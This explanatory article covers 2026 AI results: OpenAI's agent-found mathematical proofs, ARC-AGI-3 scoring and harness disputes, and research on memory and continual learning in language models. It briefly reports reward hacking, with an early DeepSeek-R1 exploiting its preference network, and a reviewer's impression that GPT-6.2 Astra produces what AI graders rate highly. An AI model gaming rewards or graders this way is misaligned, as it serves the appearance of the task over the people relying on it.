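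Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this, although its solution followed a similar method. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before publication, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that data did help, the proof is weaker evidence that the agents found the central idea themselves.

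On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The average solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models, so huge teams of agents are not always necessary. Computer-checked proofs accompany 127 of the solutions. OpenAI has not released data on the roughly nine tenths of the problems that its agents failed to solve.

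One of the solutions proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Nobody had proved it before, which counts against the claim that language models cannot go beyond human knowledge.

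Another result was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The hypothesis implies that a certain function is never zero where the real part of its input is above one half. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that became thinner the higher they looked, but OpenAI's model ruled them out in a strip of constant width. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It also cites a count by Proof of Atlas, in which the October release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

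These systems are superhuman at proving or disproving statements that mathematicians have already formulated, since many of the problems they settled had resisted the best people in the field. Mathematics also involves developing new techniques, questions and understanding, which no program can mark as right or wrong. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that AI companies' use of open problems as tests for their models could close off lines of research without producing any of the three.

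### What the agents kept between attempts

OpenAI has published much less about these systems than DeepSeek did about its own. It says it began training the Navier–Stokes model on August 28 and was still training it when it published the proof, but it does not explain how it trained the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes an earlier model to years of work on pretraining (the text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. The newer model probably learned in much the same way. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the newer model's mathematical skill comes from rewards for correct answers, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with the model before reinforcement learning.

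The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI also had about 100 agents working on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. When those agents solved that problem after about 50 hours, the company moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

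This arrangement does part of the job of the hippocampus, because it records a discovery at once and makes it available later. OpenAI describes no equivalent of consolidation, in which the agents' discoveries would have changed their weights. It replaced the model with a further trained version during the project, but does not report whether that training used the agents' discoveries. Each agent wrote about 13 million tokens on average, several times what the context windows of released models hold, so the important parts probably had to be kept in the messages and summaries.

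thezvi reports that most of the October solutions came from a single prompt, which told the model that it was meant to solve the problem even if the problem was open. Thousands of failed attempts would not have changed the model unless OpenAI later trained it on them. A mathematician who spends a year failing to prove a theorem, by contrast, usually learns something that helps with the next one.

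### Work without an answer key

Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, and AI systems have improved rapidly on these.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with right and wrong answers and performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

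One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, describes a similar unevenness. It rates the model close to most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

After a round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, an early version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 59% to 74% on AIME, but its score on ArenaHard, a test of general requests, fell from 77% to 73%. DeepSeek later added rewards from a network trained to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer, and the ArenaHard score rose to 92%. It used these rewards for only 400 steps because the model began to exploit the network when training went on longer. Part of the ArenaHard gain may have come from the test's format, which DeepSeek had also used to produce the comparisons that trained the network.

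A similar weakness may explain some complaints about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, though thezvi also reports that most feedback on the model has been negative.

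The rejected papers are evidence of a gap, but they come from one point in time, so they cannot show that the gap is growing. To show that, researchers would have to score successive models on the same open-ended tasks, as they already do with checkable ones. Models are clearly getting better at some open-ended work. The review in One Useful Thing describes asking Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. Fable compared 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers about planned public works, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. The plan may be good, but it will take months of sales to show whether it makes money.

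That delay makes such work hard to learn with GRPO. A company cannot launch the same newsletter 16 times from the same starting point and compare the profits. Even in programming, DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on larger software projects because each result took too long to check.

### How far practice goes without lifelong memory

The mathematical results show that a system can surpass the best humans at a demanding intellectual task without a memory that grows throughout its life. It can learn mostly before release and keep notes while it works. This is evidence against the strongest form of Patel's complaint that models are held back because they cannot learn on the job. But proofs suit such a system unusually well, because the full problem fits in a prompt, an agent can try thousands of ideas without harming anyone, and Lean can confirm the result.

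Open-ended research lacks some of these advantages, but that doesn't show that the agents failed because they lacked memory. A scientist may learn to pick promising questions through years of colleagues' comments. A model could perhaps learn the same judgement during training, if its developer had a reliable way to reward it. The rejected papers don't show whether the agents lacked memory or the right training. A better test would give models and new researchers the same comments on their work over several months, update the weights of only some of the models, and compare how much each group improved.

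## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can find out what a problem is by trying things and remembering what happened. People often have to do this, whereas an agent working on a famous conjecture gets the whole problem in its prompt. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, built the test from 135 small computer games with no instructions. When the Foundation released it in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but it scores only about 70% when it has to rely on its own notes from one move to the next.

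### Games with no stated goal

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the test, the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, for instance that objects persist and collide, or that some things pursue goals.

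In an invented example, the screen contains a blue square, a wall with a notch in it, a pale ring and a row of orange dots. Pressing a key slides the square until it hits something, and each move removes one dot. The square turns red if it touches the ring, and a red square can pass through the notch, which ends the level. The player has to discover all of this, including the goal of getting past the wall.

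The first level of each game teaches the controls and is easy enough that random key presses sometimes beat it. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far. The designers tested the games with players that pressed keys at random, for up to a million steps at a time, to check that random play would not beat the later levels.

The Foundation tried out 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco, who also got no instructions. Ten people attempted each game without having seen it before, and the Foundation considered the game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. At least two people solved each game in the test, so the Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of them, but a typical person might not solve them all.

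Anyone can play 25 of the games. The Foundation keeps another 55 "semi-private" and uses them to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games leak. It uses the last 55, which are fully private, for a prize competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different rules.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, counting both exploration and the solution itself. Thinking is free. For each level that the AI completes, the Foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline, *h*, by the number the AI took, *a*, and squares the result:

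level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore scores 1%. Without the squaring, it would score 10%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth has a weight of 5.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 2 |
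| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The AI in this example finishes four of the five levels but scores 4/15, or about 27%, so a model can score low despite finishing most levels. To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the 1% in the Foundation's example could not occur in an official run.

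The scoring has changed since the launch. In March, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten human testers, and that an AI could earn at most 100% on a level. By April 20, when the Foundation published its current paper, the baseline was the median for the testers who had completed the level (or the slower of the middle two, if an even number had), and an AI could earn up to 115%. If five people finish a level in 18, 20, 24, 30 and 41 actions, an AI that takes 30 would have earned 44% under the old rule and earns 64% under the new one. The change made the test somewhat easier, but it can't explain a rise from below 1% to 100%.

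Because the limit is 115% rather than 100%, an AI can make up for a slow level with a fast one, as long as it completes every level in the game. An AI can therefore score 100% without matching the baseline on every level.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the Foundation gave every model the same short prompt, telling it that it was playing a game and had to win, and provided no tools. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%. At the start of May, the Foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

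Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level. In some games it translated what it saw into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. The Foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning.

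From September, each published score is produced using one of two kinds of harness defined in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of the company's own service that preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
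|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | Common to all models | 0.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Common to all models | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Common to all models | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
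| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The perfect score appears in ARC Prize's own results table under November 17, and the Foundation included it in the annual results it announced on December 4. The Standard scores for November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that announcement. The harness also affects which model is ahead. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness but trails it 97.7% to 100% in the results table, which appears to list each model's best score.

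GPT-6 Astra completed 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median human tester, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On average it used 51.7% fewer, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Astra learned from far less play than DQN, which needed 38 days of play to learn an Atari game. The comparison favors Astra, though, because it had already learned from a vast amount of text, while DQN started with random weights.

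The baseline is a median member of the public on a first attempt, so these results don't establish that Astra is superhuman at the games. A fair test of that would compare it with the best players. Astra is efficient only in the number of actions it takes. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the Foundation paid its human testers at most about $20 a game.

The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It never treated a high score on 135 puzzles as proof of AGI. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to join the project, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AGI has not arrived while the test remains unsolved, though solving it would not mean that it had.

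### What a model loses between moves

OpenAI objected to the low July score. Its model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so the company looked for an explanation in the harness (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and their results, but not its reasons for making them. In the invented game above, an agent might guess that the ring changes the square's colour and that a red square fits the notch, so it moves to the ring to test the first guess. On the next move it sees that the square has turned red, but its guess about the notch has been discarded and it has to work that out again.

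The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed about 175,000 characters, according to Noqta. A game's earliest moves often reveal its basic rules, so an agent that loses the record of them may have to use actions to rediscover what the keys do. The squared penalty then lowers its score for every repeated experiment.

OpenAI turned on two settings that its service already offered. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning available on later moves. The second, compaction, replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first. It also wrote about a sixth as much text per game as before, presumably because it no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

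OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with these settings. The company claimed a tripling because the model scored 13.3% on the same games with the official arrangement. The official 7.8% is for the semi-private games, which are harder, so it is not directly comparable with the 38.3%. Opus 5's 30.2% was also on the harder games, so the 38.3% does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better.

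ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, some of Opus 5's lead may have come from the interface. Both positions are reasonable, because a common harness helps to compare models, while a company's own harness shows what customers can get from its model. A person without working memory would also do badly at these games, and their score would not be a good measure of their reasoning.

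GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games support OpenAI's explanation. The table compares runs in which Astra used different amounts of reasoning per move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

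With the Standard harness, more reasoning per move helped a great deal. It also lowered the total cost, because Astra needed fewer moves. When Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, more reasoning per move made almost no difference. In the Standard runs, Astra probably used much of the extra reasoning to reconstruct its earlier ideas.

Memory is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol had both settings when it scored 38.3% on the easier games, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on the harder ones without them. Astra must also be better at working out rules from what it sees. The Foundation observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the state of play. This is a world model made of written statements, rather than trained weights like MuZero's, and Astra can revise it after a single surprising move.

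### Summaries and searchable records

Compaction can discard useful information because whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later. In the invented game, a summary might leave out the orange dots because they had no visible effect in the first level. If running out of dots ends the game in the third level, the agent no longer has the observations that would explain why.

Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University tried a different method, PRO-LONG. It saves everything an agent has seen and done in a record outside the context window. The agent writes small programs to search this record, for example to find the moves on which a dot disappeared. Strands Agents, a software project that built on PRO-LONG, reports that it used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than two specialized harnesses with similar scores. The project's agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Fox and colleagues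 won first place for best paper in the Foundation's 2026 competition.

PRO-LONG resembles the hippocampus more closely than compaction or DQN's replay memory does, because the agent can retrieve individual events when they are relevant to a decision. But unlike the hippocampus, PRO-LONG keeps a complete and exact record.

Neither compaction nor PRO-LONG changes the model's weights, so the network is the same after all 55 games as it was before the first. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system learns within one game and does not test memory that lasts beyond a session.

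### Practice on similar puzzles

A model may also do well on a test because its developer trained it on similar tasks. The Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In both, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A company can have a model invent more such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, repeating the process millions of times.

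The Foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles reached the model as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, Gemini still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. It had evidently seen many ARC puzzles, but the test doesn't show how much its score depended on familiarity with the format.

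ARC-AGI-3 has stronger protection because most of its games are private and the designers checked that no single short program could solve two of them. An early experiment suggests that this protection worked. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the Foundation then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke, and zero without it. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

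By the end of the year, specially prepared systems were much better at unseen games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.6% on the fully private games. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the runners-up, reports that their system scored 1.4 points lower. The competition's systems run without internet access and are designed for this test. A high score on the private games is therefore not enough to show general intelligence, because preparing for this type of game now improves results on new examples.

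It is hard to tell how much preparation of this kind contributed to Astra's score. Astra may use few moves because it reasons better than people about unfamiliar rules, or because it has learned what kinds of rules such games tend to have. The harness had a large effect even though the weights were the same in both conditions, so training on similar games was not enough by itself. But practice may still have helped, since a model that had practised would also benefit from remembering its reasoning. A better test would use games by other designers, with a different look and different controls, written after the model had finished training.

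The Foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that the test will focus on tasks that require new ideas, because the Foundation considers applying known ones a largely solved problem.

### A brain-inspired network and its ablation

Researchers have also used the older grid puzzles to directly test a design taken from the brain. In 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM. It has 27 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model, and it learned from about 1,000 puzzles without any earlier training on text. The company reported that HRM solved about 40% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than some well-known language models.

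HRM was inspired by the way different regions of the brain work at different speeds. It has a slow module meant for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation. The fast module runs for several steps, the slow module updates once using the result, and the fast module starts again from there. This whole process repeats in an outer loop, in which the network produces an answer, feeds its internal state back in and improves the answer, up to a set number of times.

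ARC Prize examined HRM in August 2025, in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is impressive for such a small network, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

When the Foundation replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's, although nobody had tuned the replacement. The outer loop mattered much more, since going from no refinement to a single round raised the score by 13 points. HRM's training data included the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle. When the Foundation trained it on only those examples, it still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% when it trained on everything. Most of its skill therefore came from training on examples for the same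 puzzles it had to solve, and relatively little from learning about puzzles in general.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on the 2025 competition, describes Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which keeps the repeated refinement but replaces the two modules with one small network. With 7 million weights, the model solved about 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

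These results show why a brain-inspired design needs an ablation before its success can count as evidence for the idea from neuroscience. DQN's Breakout score fell sharply when replay was removed, so replay did contribute to its success. HRM's hierarchy contributed little, and most of the benefit came from revising an answer several times, a technique that does not depend on any particular theory of the brain. Working at several speeds may still be useful to the brain, which does much more than solve grid puzzles.

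## Language models given long-term memory and sleep

A language model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in minutes, but it begins the next session with the same weights as before. Developers can make it remember what happened either by storing a text record that the model reads later or by using the experience to change the weights. Almost all deployed assistants rely on stored text. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried changing the weights, often with designs modelled on how the brain consolidates memories.

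### Notes, summaries and searchable records

Deployed assistants add saved notes to new conversations and summarize long ones. For larger collections of text, developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a database for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Meta researchers introduced the method in 2020. The publication Transformer reports that everyone now uses it, for example whenever ChatGPT or Gemini searches the web.

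Notes take effect at once, and a user can read, correct or delete them. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) describes their limits. A store that keeps everything grows without end, while one that summarizes may drop details that matter later. Models also use information less reliably as the context gets longer, and a frozen model can interpret notes only with the skills it had at release. The researchers, most of whom specialize in continual learning, propose using notes for fast learning and occasionally training the model on what the notes contain, much as the hippocampus is thought to train the cortex. They don't want to replace notes with constant weight changes, because those cause forgetting.

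A language model can learn a lot from good notes even when its weights are frozen. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Hippocam around DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When the agent finishes part of a task, a helper model replaces the record of the work with a summary of its results and lessons. Later, another helper merges old summaries into shorter, more general ones. Hippocam keeps the original records, so it can open a summary and recover the details. After practice, it completed 97.8% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, compared with 78.4% for the same model with no added memory. On a test of memory for interleaved tasks, Hippocam scored 88.7% and the next best system scored 50.4%.

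Badly chosen notes can make a model perform worse, however. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the model scored 67% without a memory system, but only 57% and 59% with two of the rival systems. It scored 82% with Hippocam, but 92% with a system called ACE.

### Hope: blocks that learn at different speeds

Hope, a design from Google Research, changes some of its weights as it reads. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Attention, the part of a transformer that retrieves information from the context window, takes in each new token immediately but keeps nothing once the context is gone. The feed-forward layers, which store much of the model's general knowledge, stop changing when training ends. Hope adds memories that change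 at speeds between these two extremes.

It does this partly by replacing each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks, each with its own schedule. A block's weights, *θ*, stay fixed for *C* tokens and then change all at once:

new *θ* = old *θ* − sum of the corrections from the last *C* tokens

Each correction is a learning rate multiplied by a gradient, as in ordinary training. Suppose three blocks update every 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, and the model reads a 50,000-token manual. The first block changes 100 times, the second 10 times and the third once. By the last chapter, the first block may have overwritten what it learned from the opening pages, but the slower blocks may still hold some of it.

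Hope also replaces attention with a modified version of Titans, a memory that Google introduced in December 2024. Titans is a small network, *M*, that learns associations while the model reads. The model turns each token into a key, *k*, and a value, *v*, which are both lists of numbers, and *M* learns to produce the value when given the key. Its loss is

*L* = |*M*(*k*) − *v*|²

When *M* predicts part of the text poorly, the loss is large and *M* changes a lot. In Titans, the rules that determine the keys, the values, the size of each change and the rate of forgetting stay fixed after training. In Hope, most of these rules also change as the model reads, so it adjusts how it learns as well as what it has learned. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and adds only the chain of blocks.

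### What Hope remembered

Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, into Hope-Attention. They used the trained layers as the starting point for the new blocks, then trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. In three tests, the models had to learn new categories of text in stages, such as 77 kinds of questions bank customers ask. Hope-Attention beat both DeepMind's 2017 method of protecting important weights and the ordinary Llama models, which had received the same extra training and saw the examples in their prompts.

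Another test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not been trained on. When an ordinary model learned one language and then the other in its context, it translated almost as poorly as if it had learned neither. Versions of Hope with one, two and three extra levels of memory forgot less with each added level. The version with three translated nearly as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately.

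The researchers also trained small models from scratch. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on language and common-sense tests, 760 million weights | 50.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 | not reported |
| The same, 1.3 billion weights | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 | not reported |
| Finding a number in 16,000 tokens of text | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 94.4 |
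| Finding a long random identifier in 16,000 tokens | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |

Hope did better than the transformer on general tests but was much worse at finding an exact detail, because the transformer's attention keeps every token while Hope compresses them. Hope-Attention could find exact details but was only slightly better than the transformer. Hope's memory therefore works better as an addition to the context window than as a replacement for it.

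Behrouz and colleagues regard catastrophic forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network of limited size has to discard something to make room, and they do not claim to have solved it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning was not new and that it probably just makes models "forget a little bit less". Liu also pointed out that people still prepare the training data, whereas a person at work has to decide what is worth learning. The roboticist Chris Paxton noted that the models trained from scratch were much smaller than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which may have about a trillion weights.

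### A model that sleeps

Hope learns only while it is taking in text. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds a sleep phase, in which the model takes in almost nothing new and works on the information it already has. While awake, the model reads text and its blocks update on their schedules. Sleep begins just before a fast block is due to update, because the update might erase something the slower blocks have not yet learned.

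Suppose a fast block changes every 1,000 tokens and the next block every 10,000. Memory transfer then works as follows:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next change but does not apply it yet.
2. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher keeps the old fast block. The student has the changed one, plus a small set of new weights in the slower block.
3. It trains only the new weights, until the student's answers resemble the teacher's. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each word, and earns rewards for continuing the teacher's text with the same meaning or similar wording.
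4. It applies the change to the fast block and clears the small additions which that block received in earlier sleeps.

The slower block receives ten of these additions for every change to its own main weights. The transfer cannot overwrite the older weights because they stay frozen while it runs.

Then the model "dreams" by writing study material about a recent text, such as statements that follow from it. While the model writes, the system also switches on a randomly chosen group of weights to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the most promising samples and some random ones, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the samples that improve the copy's score on a task. The model therefore needs a scored task to learn what to dream about, much as DQN needed the game's score.

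One experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about passages that were no longer in its input. SEAL, an earlier method from 2025, also trains a model to write its own study material, but it has no sleep cycle.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
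| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without the random group of weights | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain came from writing study material, which SEAL already did. The full sleep system scored two or three points higher than SEAL. Similarly, when O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 invented facts, varied examples worked far better than repetition.

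The other gains were modest too. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, sleep raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from 73.8% to 79.2%. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, reached 76.4%. The difference between the two methods is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. With sleep, a model with 1 billion weights solved 80% of a set of ARC puzzles, compared with 72.5% with SEAL. But the set had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had left out puzzles that were too hard for the standard set-up.

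### Which brain parallels do real work

Learning at different speeds measurably affects these systems. Adding levels reduced forgetting in the language test, and performance on long documents fell when Behrouz and colleagues made the slowest block change more often. This drop suggests that a slow memory helps because it is slow, and not simply because it gives the model more blocks. The sleep system preserves memories by transferring them before the fast store overwrites them, and the hippocampus is thought to serve the same function by replaying events to the cortex.

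The comparison with brain waves is only an analogy. *Nested Learning* likens fast blocks to gamma waves, which rise and fall 30 to 150 times a second, and slow blocks to the slower waves linked to memory. But Hope's blocks update after set numbers of tokens, and nothing in them oscillates or coordinates distant regions as brain waves seem to. The paper also cites children who live largely normal lives after surgeons remove or disconnect half the brain as evidence that brain tissue is uniform and reusable, but Hope would work the same way if that were false.

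The sleep paper links memory transfer to deep sleep and dreaming to REM sleep, the phase in which people dream most vividly. Writing study material helped a great deal, but it doesn't depend on a theory of REM sleep. Randomly mixing knowledge is closer to a real dream, and it added about one point after a single passage. The model also sleeps whenever a block is due to change, rather than once a night.

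### Summaries against nightly training

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, compared repeated summarizing with changing the weights. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten long conversations between a programmer and an assistant, each of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, 1,146 questions about the conversations.

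For the first method, they summarized each conversation to a sixth of its length, roughly the ratio reported for Anthropic's Claude Code, and added a new conversation of about 60,000 tokens on the same project. They did this three times. They then put the latest summary and the newest conversation in the model's prompt and asked it questions about the original conversation.

For the second method, Claude extracted facts from all four conversations and wrote about 20 short exchanges for each fact, varying the type of question. This produced roughly 18,000 training examples per project. The researchers used them to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. The model then answered with only the question in its prompt.

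| What the model had | User's preferences | Corrected mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Summary after three rounds | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Adapter | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Full original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Most of the loss from summarizing came in the first round, when the score fell to 43.2%. The summaries kept general preferences better than specific details, such as a server's address. The adapter kept many of these details but still lost about a quarter of the corrections.

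Training took about 1.5 hours per project on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, or 8.2 hours on a high-end gaming card. The researchers estimated that the whole process costs about $5 per user per night on rented hardware, which is about $1,800 a year if it runs every night. Someone who owns the hardware would pay only for using Claude.

These results show that repeated summaries are a poor long-term memory, but not that changing the weights is better than keeping good records, because Dennis and colleagues did not test a searchable store. A system like Hippocam could have looked up the server's address in the original conversation. The adapter also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on facts taken from the full text, while the summaries had to be written without knowing the questions. Each update trained a fresh adapter on facts from all the conversations so far, which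 avoids catastrophic forgetting but requires more training as the history grows.

### Fifty facts, one after another

*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance and two Chinese universities, tests model updates that build on one another. A model reads a short text and writes questions that the text might help answer later. A frozen copy answers with the text in view, while a second copy learns to give the same answers without it. Only weights newly added to the feed-forward layers change. One version makes small adjustments to existing connections, and the other adds new units. The researchers named the two versions after the brain's ability to strengthen synapses and grow new ones, but say the mechanisms are not equivalent.

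They measured how much of the benefit of having the text survived once it was gone:

consolidation rate = (score after the update − score before) / (score with the text − score before)

If a model answers 20% of questions without a text, 80% with it and 70% after the update, the rate is 50/60, or 83%. A second measure, the retention rate, is the share of its earlier performance on other material that the model keeps.

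In the main test, a model with 14 billion weights learned 50 changed facts one at a time. The version of Cortex that adds units finished with a consolidation rate of 88.9%, compared with 28.5% for the best older method for editing facts. Its retention rate was 99.8%. Four of the older methods damaged the model so badly that it repeated itself or ran on to the length limit in more than 86% of its answers. This never happened with the new version of Cortex. It added about 740,000 weights per fact, or 37 million for all 50.

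Zhang and colleagues limited forgetting partly by replaying old questions. Before each update, they had the model answer them again, then trained it to preserve those answers, without keeping the texts. This replay is closer to what the brain seems to do than DQN's store of exact screen images.

Other tests went less well, sometimes in ways that the target score did not reveal:

- **Household tasks.** The version that adjusts existing connections taught the open model GPT-OSS-20B to do the tasks as well as if it had the instructions in its prompt. But its retention rate on other material fell to 23%. The version that adds units kept 95%.
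- **Customer service.** The same model's success rate was 60.3% without written advice and 64.7% with it. After the version that adjusts connections tried to build in the advice, it fell to 56.3%.
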